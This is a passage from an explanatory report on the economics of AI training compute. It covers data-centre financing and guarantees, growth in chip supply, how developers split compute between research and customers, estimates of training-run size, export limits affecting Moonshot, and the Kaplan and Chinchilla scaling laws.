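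AI developers without such cash flows have also found lenders. In November 2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion, it announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt linked to the plan, the largest part of it $34.5 billion for Google's TPU chips. This money goes to a company created only for the deal, which buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go to the lenders, who can claim the chips if Anthropic defaults.

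Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has also promised most of the lenders that it will cover losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders with this protection accepted 5.75 percent interest on $24 billion, while those without it, who are also last in line for repayment, wanted 8.5 percent on $4.5 billion. Google similarly backs the rent on five data centres, whose builders borrowed another $15.2 billion.

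Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. The Anthropic case does show that investors will lend very large sums against a young company's future revenue. But these lenders also rely heavily on the company's suppliers, and Broadcom's guarantee covers 87 percent of the chip debt. Broadcom and Google also profit from the AI boom, so if a general slump caused Anthropic to default, they would have to pay on their guarantees when their own businesses were weaker.

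The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was becoming more likely to spread. Google's guarantee is an example of circular financing, because it supports the rent on buildings that will house Google's own chips. The Bank expects large technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 amount, and puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments above $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank said these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

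By then investors were already nervous. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 13 percent on 29 October, the company's worst day ever on the stock market, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Amazon's shares fell about 7 percent that evening. In one week in November, companies listed on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices later partly recovered.

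But demand for AI had not fallen. In the quarter that disappointed Alphabet's shareholders, Google's cloud revenue more than doubled. Microsoft's cloud revenue grew 48 percent, its shares rose, and its finance chief said customers still wanted more computing than it could supply. Chittum attributes Alphabet's fall to weak growth in search advertising, and Amazon's heavy spending had made its free cash flow deeply negative.

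A rough calculation suggests why fast-growing revenue has not reassured investors. Google says about 65 percent of its recent technical investment went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. If both figures held for all the spending in Vanguard's chart from 2024 to 2026, the equipment would lose about $155 billion of its value each year. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026. That would cover the equipment's lost value but leave little for electricity, buildings or staff. Some of the equipment serves other businesses, so this comparison is too harsh, but AI revenue must keep multiplying for the purchases already made to pay off.

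### The world's supply grows more slowly than training runs

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. If budgets grow 1.7 times a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing each year, new capacity should also grow about 2.5 times a year (1.7 × 1.49). The table compares this with the other growth rates, all from Epoch AI.

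| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the leading training runs | 5 times | 5 months |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4 times | 6 months |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3 times | 8 months |
| New AI computing capacity sold | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Large cloud companies' capital spending | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| The same companies' operating cash flow | 1.23 times | 40 months |

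Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips for some time because each run uses little of that supply. At the end of 2025, the world had AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s in operation. Training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which is about 0.2 percent of what those chips could do in a year. If the largest run's share doubled every year, it would reach 100 percent in about nine years. The limit will matter sooner because a company also needs chips for its experiments and customers.

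Customers' needs may be growing especially fast. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run models of a given size is growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that Google and other companies process has been growing about 10-fold a year. The comparison is loose because a token count doesn't show how large the models were. The unsold Blackwell capacity of November 2026 is also not what a simple shortage would produce. But if demand does grow this much faster than supply, every chip a company assigns to training will cost it more in lost sales.

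AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an earlier projection that started from chip production, has held up well. It predicted that the world's AI computing would grow by a factor of 2.25 each year, from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. That growth rate implied about 19 million at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold 20 million by then.

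### When two companies would run out of room

Leading developers' compute can grow faster than the world's supply if they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and Anthropic probably more than a million. Together they had 15 to 20 percent of the chips in operation. Even with xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta included, the share was probably under half. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image generation and other uses.

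Suppose the two companies start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, and after t years it is

20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

which gives 41 percent after two and a half years and 84 percent after five. They would have all of it after about five years and seven months, and well before then they would be competing with Google, Meta and xAI for the same chips.

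The date depends heavily on the two growth rates. If the world's total grows only 2.5-fold a year, as it eventually will if sales keep to their present trend, the two companies reach the limit of supply in about three and a half years. If their own growth also slows to 3-fold a year, they reach it in almost nine. The range from 2029 to 2035 is too wide to plan around, but the companies reach the limit in every case where they grow faster than supply.

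After that, a developer's compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply. Epoch AI argues that quadrupling compute every year would then require capital spending to more than double annually. At the 49 percent price-performance trend, spending would have to grow 2.7 times a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, which is roughly a sixth of the world's present output. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, compute would grow more slowly, but it wouldn't stop suddenly, because even with flat spending, companies would add new and better chips to their existing ones each year.

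### Memory, packaging, power and building time

More money does not immediately produce more chips. An AI chip consists of a processor and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory. In a step called advanced packaging, a manufacturer mounts these side by side on a shared base so that data can pass between them quickly. Epoch AI found that packaging and memory limited AI chip production in 2025, while the supply of processors did not. A new processor factory would therefore have added few finished chips. High-bandwidth memory rose from 52 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components in early 2024 to 63 percent by 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. When memory is scarce, part of any increase in spending goes to higher memory prices. Capital spending can then grow 70 percent a year while capacity grows by less than the usual 2.5 times.

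The AI chips that Epoch AI tracks would draw more than 10 gigawatts of electricity, excluding cooling and the rest of the data centre, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and the company forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, so going from 1.9 to 12 gigawatts would cost about $380 billion, though OpenAI would mostly pay this gradually as rent.

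Power is not a serious obstacle for the billion-dollar training run. Its 400 million H100-hours would take 100,000 chips five and a half months. Based on OpenAI's figures, each H100-equivalent needs about 1.1 kilowatts, so the run would need 110 megawatts. xAI's first Colossus data centre draws around 300 megawatts. A run costing ten times as much over the same period would need more than a gigawatt, and only a few sites are that large.

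Building such a site takes years. Epoch AI estimated how long companies wait for new compute, depending on the size of the investment.

| Investment in compute | What the company has to do | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About half a year |
| About $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
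| About $30 billion | Have a chip factory upgraded | About 2 years |
| About $300 billion | Have a new advanced chip factory built | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the wait. Investors also prefer to see what one round of spending earns before they pay for the next, so longer waits slow growth. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's stock of compute, then worth about $15 billion, would reach $1 trillion around 2030 if it kept growing 2.2 times a year, but around 2035 if longer waits slowed that growth.

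The slowdown has not appeared in OpenAI's budget, which is set to triple in 2026. One reason may be that investors have committed money before seeing results, as with the loans for Anthropic's data centres. Anthropic and its partners are also building on five sites at once, and some projects go much faster than average, such as xAI's Colossus, which was finished in 122 days. Other projects are slow, and Meta's Hyperion site will probably take four to five years. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside companies were late delivering capacity.

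The waits make the near future easier to predict. Most of the large data centres running in late 2028 will need to be under way by the end of 2026, so forecasters can use permits, power contracts and construction work to roughly estimate capacity two years ahead. Beyond that, the forecast depends on decisions that companies have yet to make.

### Export limits and the case of Moonshot

A government can also cut off the supply. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72 percent of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, counting chips China made itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

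Chinese developers have made up part of the difference by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this by requiring a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Moonshot, one of the affected companies, made Kimi K2.6, the most capable open model on Epoch AI's index in May 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses its overseas access entirely. By simple arithmetic, a company that lost half its chips and kept its training runs the same size would also see that gap double,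 because each run would take twice as long.

So far this is only a company's reported expectation, and Moonshot has an interest in making the rule's effects sound severe. If Moonshot loses the chips over the next two years and its releases slow down or its models fall further behind, that will support the link between compute and progress. If it loses the chips but keeps pace, compute may matter less than the chain implies, unless Moonshot has found other chips or trained more on American models' outputs.

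### Signs that the link is failing

The first sign of a slowdown will probably be cuts to company spending plans, but the reason for a cut matters. Microsoft's $5 billion reduction was due to late deliveries, and its customers still wanted more computing. A large cloud company cancelling sites because it could not find customers for them would count much more strongly against a forecast of continued growth.

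Lenders might react at about the same time. They accepted 8.5 percent interest on the unguaranteed part of Anthropic's chip debt. If they demanded much higher rates on similar loans, or refused to lend without a supplier's guarantee, the companies with the least cash of their own would have to slow down first. If lenders called on one of Broadcom's or Google's guarantees, that would be a clear sign of failure.

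Revenue matters most at the companies that train the models. Anthropic's compute bill was about 60 percent of its annualised revenue in the summer of 2026. Investors would have to cover more of each new training run if that share rose towards 100 percent, or if the two companies' combined revenue grew less than threefold a year while their compute bills kept growing three- or fourfold.

In a shortage of chips, unlike a shortage of money, spending would keep rising while new capacity grew more slowly than 2.5 times a year, and the extra money would go into higher memory prices and rents. If demand were failing instead, rents would fall and chips would sit unused.

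A slowdown will probably appear last in the training runs. Data centres that companies began building in 2026 will still be opening in 2028, so compute could keep growing for a year or two after new orders stop. Developers also no longer publish the size of their largest runs, so a slowdown might be well under way before outsiders could measure it.

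## Estimating how much compute reaches one training run

Only a small part of an AI developer's compute bill pays for training any one model. Many of the developer's chips run models for customers. Others run experiments, generate text and practice problems for training later models, or train models that the developer never releases. To estimate the size of a training run from a developer's spending, a forecaster has to know what share of the compute goes to research and development (R&D) and what share of that goes to final training runs.

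### How companies split compute between research and customers

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI has also collected figures in dollars for three other companies.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
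| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Their revenues in the periods covered were only $53 million and $27 million, so they had little inference to pay for.

The Anthropic figures are less reliable. They come from projections that The Information reported in December 2025, and Epoch AI calculated the inference cost from a reported gross margin of 40 percent. But Anthropic's later accounts support the total of $6.8 billion. Its compute and infrastructure cost $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and $4.4 billion in the first nine months, according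 to the research firm Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. Reaching $6.8 billion would therefore take $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter, compared with about $2 billion in the third.

A company's compute bill can also leave out computing that others do with its models. For example, Microsoft hosts OpenAI models itself and sells access to them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes this as a category that Epoch may track separately in future. Including it would raise inference's share of all the computing done with OpenAI's models.

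### Final training runs at three companies

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates the share of R&D compute that went into models the companies released. The last column multiplies these shares by the totals.

| Company and spending period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Final runs in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
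| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their listing documents. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate that relied on media reports. Companies pay for a model's compute some months before its release, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period to the models released one quarter later.

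To estimate what the Chinese companies' training runs cost, they took each model's FLOP, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and used the budget formula in reverse to convert it to dollars. They assumed that both companies used Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips. They therefore assumed a low utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for pre-training and for fine-tuning on example answers. They also assumed that each chip rented for $1.50 to $3 an hour. On these assumptions, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs between $1.2 million and $5.6 million.

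Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning, which includes a lot of inference. The study's main text gives a range of 5 to 20 percent, but its appendix gives 1 to 10 percent. The choice of range could change the estimate a good deal for a model that had a lot of this training, since halving utilisation doubles the cost of each operation.

Denain and Wu then repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random values for the uncertain inputs. Each repetition used one rent and one utilisation for all the models, because market conditions affect them together. Errors in these inputs therefore do not average out across models. The ranges for rent and pre-training utilisation alone make a share uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction. That would put Z.ai's share between 6 and 25 percent and MiniMax's between 11 and 45 percent.

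MiniMax's range should be even wider because of Hailuo 02, a video model whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. This calculation removes Hailuo's training runs but leaves its experiments in the total, so it understates the share for MiniMax's other models.

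The totals have problems too. Z.ai's total covers only computing bought from outside suppliers, not any research on its own equipment, so its true share may be lower than 12.3 percent. MiniMax's total is $141 million for four quarters, but Epoch AI's other breakdown puts the company's spending at $142 million for three of those quarters. If the three-quarter figure is right, the full-year total must be higher and MiniMax's share lower.

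A forecaster has little reason to assume a higher share for a company that is behind the leaders. Such a company might need fewer experiments, because it can read published research or train on the leaders' outputs. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. But Z.ai's share does not fit, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Epoch AI doubts, in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, that copying favours poorer companies much, since richer ones can copy too.

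If final training runs account for 10 to 25 percent of R&D compute spending, the billion-dollar run implies $4 billion to $10 billion of R&D compute. If R&D takes half of all compute, as it did at OpenAI in 2025, total compute spending is $8 billion to $20 billion. Both ranges could be too low because they assume the company did no other final training runs that year. If the billion-dollar run were only half of that year's final training, both ranges would double.

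OpenAI was probably spending enough in 2025 to afford such a run. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts, which show costs of $34 billion. Close to half of that was paid to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier.

### A share of dollars is not a share of FLOP

Denain and Wu stress that they measured spending, not operations. Experiments keep chips less busy than a final run does, because jobs fail, researchers stop to fix errors, and chips wait between tests. If experiments reach 20 percent utilisation and final runs reach 35 percent, final runs that take 10 percent of the dollars would perform 16 percent of the FLOP, and those that take 25 percent would perform 37 percent.

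Heavy use of reinforcement learning, by contrast, lowers the total. If half of the billion-dollar run's chip-hours went to reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilisation, and the rest stayed at 35 percent, the run's total would fall by about a third, from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 3.2 × 10²⁶, at the same cost.

The price of compute can also vary within a single company. Anthropic's compute bill rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $9.9 billion in the third. The second-quarter figure is from the prospectus for its planned share offering, cited in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). About $5 billion of the third-quarter bill was for short-term compute, which Anthropic said "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term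 compute*).

Anthropic did not put a number on "significantly". If short-term compute cost 50 percent more, and the company had bought none in the second quarter, its compute would have grown by 46 percent while its bill grew by 76 percent. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity from its own long-term data centre deals. Its compute could then grow faster than its spending.

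Anthropic's offering documents are the best new evidence on its total compute spending since Denain and Wu's study, but the total is not enough to estimate training spending closely. Sacra puts the total at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and notes that it includes more than the cost of serving customers. If 60 percent still went to R&D, as in 2025, R&D compute would have cost $11.3 billion. If final training runs took 10 to 25 percent of that, they would have cost $1.1 billion to $2.8 billion. The 60 percent share is the least certain of these figures, because Anthropic's revenue grew thirteenfold from the same period a year earlier, and serving customers may have taken a larger share of its chips.

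### How a changing share distorts the trend

Forecasters often project a company's total compute and assume that the compute used in its training runs will grow at the same rate. This is right only if the share of compute that goes to final runs stays constant. The table shows the effect of a changing share over two years.

| Growth of total compute per year | Share for final runs at the start | Share two years later | Growth of final-run compute per year |
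|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 10% | 10% | 3 times |
| 3 times | 10% | 25% | 4.7 times |
| 3 times | 25% | 10% | 1.9 times |
| 2 times | 25% | 10% | 1.3 times |

In the second row, an outsider who saw only the training runs might conclude that the company's resources were growing almost fivefold a year. Final runs can grow faster than total compute only temporarily, because their share of it cannot rise above 100 percent. If total compute tripled each year and final runs grew fivefold, a share of 10 percent would reach 25 percent in less than two years and 100 percent in four and a half. The growth of final runs would have to slow before then, because at 100 percent the company would have no chips left for experiments or customers.

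The last row shows the opposite mistake. Total compute doubles every year while training compute barely grows, so someone judging by total spending would overestimate the growth in training compute. A rush of new customers or a decision to run more experiments could cause this gap.

The share of OpenAI's compute that goes to R&D has already fallen. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew 4.5-fold, from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. If R&D's share fell from 70 percent in 2024 to 50 percent in 2025, R&D compute grew 3.2-fold. The 70 percent is a guess, since Epoch AI says only that the share was higher in 2024 than in 2025.

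The cost of the largest runs is not enough to tell whether one run's share of compute spending is rising or falling across the industry. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, found that this cost grew by a factor of 2.8 a year. At a company whose compute spending quadruples every year, as Anthropic's has, a run whose cost grows at that rate would fall from 10 percent of spending to 5 percent in two years. At Epoch AI's more recent rate of 3.5 a year, it would fall only to about 8 percent.

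### How many chips, for how long

The billion-dollar run's 400 million chip-hours could come from many chips over a short time or fewer over a long time. The run needs about 560,000 H100s if it lasts 30 days, 170,000 if it lasts 100 days, and 46,000 if it lasts a year. The 100-day run would have taken a tenth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 and more than a quarter of xAI's. xAI was then the fifth-largest developer in Epoch AI's data, with the equivalent of 615,000 H100s.

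Very short runs waste compute, partly because they need larger clusters, where utilisation is lower. The other reason is that training proceeds in steps that must run one after another. Extra chips let the model process more text per step, but beyond a certain amount, more text hardly improves the adjustment each step makes.

Very long runs have a different cost, which is that the developer starts with older chips and methods. Suppose it has to finish by a fixed date, and that the cluster it could use grows by a factor of G for every year it waits. A run of L years that keeps its starting cluster throughout then performs computation proportional to

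L × G⁻ᴸ

which is largest when L = 1 ÷ ln G. Epoch AI's trends for the number of chips in leading runs (1.69 times a year) and the speed of each chip (1.41 times) multiply to a G of about 2.4, and the best length is then 14 months. Starting ten months earlier, for a two-year run, would give about 17 percent less computation, because the cluster would be so much smaller.

Better methods lower the limit on run length further. If they make training three times as efficient each year, G becomes about 7 and the best run length is six months. Developers can partly get around this limit by adding chips or changing methods during a run. But they also need time for testing before release, and each extra month of training keeps the chips from being used for experiments or to serve customers.

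This limit affects the growth trend because part of the growth since 2018 has come from runs getting 1.53 times longer each year. At that pace, a 100-day run would pass six months in about a year and a half and 14 months in less than three and a half years. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute grows about 2.7 times a year instead of 4.2, unless developers add chips faster.

### Estimating a run when the developer publishes nothing

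The 6ND rule gives a run's compute directly, but only if the developer publishes enough detail. For example, Sacra reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but the rule also requires the number of training tokens.

For many closed models, outsiders don't know the model's size or how much data it was trained on, so they have to estimate training compute from the hardware. This works best when a known cluster trained only that model between known dates. Otherwise, they have to start with the company's total compute and estimate how much of it went to the training run. This is possible for OpenAI because it has disclosed its electricity capacity.

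That capacity was 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts a year later. How much computing a gigawatt supports depends on the chips, because newer ones do more per watt. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI needed about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2024 and 1.1 in 2025. If the company's capacity grew at a steady rate through 2025, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents, which could supply 7.9 billion chip-hours in the year. Allotting half of those to R&D, and a tenth of that half to final runs, leaves 390 million chip-hours. At 35 percent utilisation, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost exactly the size of the billion-dollar run.

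The errors multiply at each step. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 is 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. Combining that with a final-run share of 10 to 25 percent and utilisation of 30 to 50 percent gives a range of 3 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This total covers all the models OpenAI finished training in the year, so it is only an upper limit on the size of the largest run.

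Data on closed models have been sparse since early 2025. The largest run for which Epoch AI has an estimate is still Grok 4, from July 2025. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest run would have passed 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. A developer could have trained a larger model without disclosing it, so the lack of a larger known run is not evidence that growth stopped. But recent data also give little direct support to the fivefold trend.

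Budgets offer a rough check. A run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $8 billion at $2.50 an hour and 35 percent utilisation, or $3 billion to $4 billion at $1.50 an hour and 50 percent utilisation. Both estimates exceed the $1.1 billion to $2.8 billion that Anthropic would have spent on final runs in the first nine months of 2026 if it had kept to the earlier shares. To stay on the trend, Anthropic would have needed to spend a larger share on final runs or pay less per operation, perhaps by training with 8-bit numbers.

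## Dividing compute between model size and training data

A forecaster cannot work out how large a model will be from its training compute alone. Under the 6ND rule, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could train 500 billion parameters on 167 trillion tokens, or 10 trillion parameters on 8 trillion tokens. The developer chooses the split, and the standard advice on that choice changed sharply in 2022.

### The 2020 rule and the 2022 rule

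A split between model size and training data is compute-optimal if it gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the compute-optimal number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

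Developers accordingly built large models and trained them on relatively few tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. MT-NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer after training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they varied model size within each of nine compute budgets. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because very small models could not make full use of the data and very large ones saw too little of it. Third, they fitted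 a formula for loss to all the runs. The three methods estimated that the best model size grows in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, respectively, which means that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter.

DeepMind researchers tested this against their company's Gopher model, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0 percent. Chinchilla did worse in only four subjects, and it takes about a quarter as much compute to run. Chinchilla also used a newer training algorithm and a slightly different mix of text, so its higher score may not be due entirely to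 the change in model size and amount of data. The test also compared only one pair of large models.

At 20 tokens per parameter, the 6ND rule becomes C = 120 × N², so the best model size is √(C ÷ 120). A developer with 100 times the compute should train a model ten times as large on ten times as many tokens. Under the 2020 rule, the model would be 29 times as large.

### Why the two studies disagreed

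Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how much the training program adjusts the parameters at each step. Developers usually lower it gradually towards the end of a run, which reduces the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for all their models, so a model they measured partway through had not yet gained this reduction in loss.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested that explanation with over 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They first reproduced the 2020 result as it stood before Kaplan and colleagues corrected for batch size, then changed one thing at a time. The table shows the exponent for model size after each change, for one of their two datasets.

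| Training set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 set-up | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the batch size and learning rate for each model size, with no final lowering | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every word or word piece in its vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the compute count misses about 10 percent of the compute in the larger models that Porian and colleagues trained, but about 90 percent in the smallest. During the warm-up at the start of training, the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 set-up, the warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for models of every size, and a small model might need fewer tokens than that in total. Small models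 therefore seemed to need a lot of data, so the need for data seemed to grow slowly with scale. The learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed, made little difference.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes more of the gap to how the 2020 study counted parameters. Pearce and Song started from the Chinchilla formula, left out the embedding parameters, and limited the calculation to the small model sizes of 2020. The exponent rose to between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. The two explanations weight the causes differently, but both trace the 2020 exponent to details that matter in very small models and fade in large ones. Both also arrive at an exponent of about 0.5, so forecasters have little reason to use the 2020 rule today.

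### How far to trust 20 tokens per parameter

Hoffmann and colleagues published a formula that implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, but their other two methods supported a ratio of 20, which they used to train Chinchilla. To find the reason for the mismatch, *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered about 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The new fit gives about 20, in line with the other methods.

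One of the 2022 study's lead authors later confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit. Rounding in the published numbers made the formula worse. The early stop also explains why the study reported its exponents to within 0.001. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

The corrected formula is much less precise. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, it is consistent with a best ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the best model could range from 4.6 trillion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens to 1.4 trillion parameters trained on 58 trillion tokens.

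Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the 2022 study's stated parameter counts differ by up to 15 percent from the counts implied by its descriptions of the models. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters stays near 20 whichever counts they use. When they deliberately multiplied all the counts by a constant, the ratio changed but stayed steady as compute grew. Adding a constant to all the counts, which is roughly what including or excluding embeddings does, made the ratio drift with compute.

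Both of these checks reuse the training runs from 2022, so they cannot show whether 20 tokens per parameter is right for newer text or newer kinds of model. Porian and colleagues trained new models and got ratios of 11 to 22, but their largest model had only 901 million parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite work by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in which the best ratio was lower for better text. Applying any of these ratios to a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP also requires a long extrapolation, since that is more than 800 times the roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP used to train Chinchilla.

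### Why developers train small models for longer

The 20-to-1 ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a developer also pays to run the finished model. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, so a model half the size costs about half as much to run. Training a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter costs more at first but can save money when the model is run.

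Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out when this pays. They fixed the quality that the developer wants and looked for the model with the lowest total of training and running costs,

6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

where T is the number of tokens the model will process for customers. Suppose a developer plans a compute-optimal model of 13 billion parameters and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens. Training a model of 7 billion parameters to the same quality would cut the total compute by 17 percent. For a 30-billion-parameter model that will process 10 trillion tokens, the better choice has 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the training data, and it saves 28 percent. These figures rest on the faulty 2022 formula, so the exact savings are doubtful. The direction is not, because it follows from the lower running cost of a small model.

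The savings depend on small models continuing to improve as they train on more data. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that the loss kept falling, though they went beyond 1,000 tokens per parameter only with their smallest model, which has 150 million parameters. At very high ratios, the loss fell more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary runs predicts, so forecasts that use such a formula will be too optimistic about small models trained for very long.

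Developers have moved well above 20 training tokens per parameter. Meta trained its Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens and its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion. Between the 70-billion-parameter models in the two families, the ratio rose from 29 to 214 and training compute rose 7.5-fold. The smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, had a ratio of about 1,900, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

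Letting a model try a problem many times strengthens the case for small models, because a smaller model gets more attempts for the same money. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fixed both the training budget and the budget for attempts, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Across eight simple tasks, the best models were much smaller, and trained for much longer, than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The team then trained models of this kind, which did better than Chinchilla-style ones.

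However, all the models had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and counting any right attempt as a success assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. The result might reverse on hard problems. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) expects larger models to gain more from a growing inference budget, since a small model may lose track of a long argument or miss patterns it needs.

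### Total and active parameters

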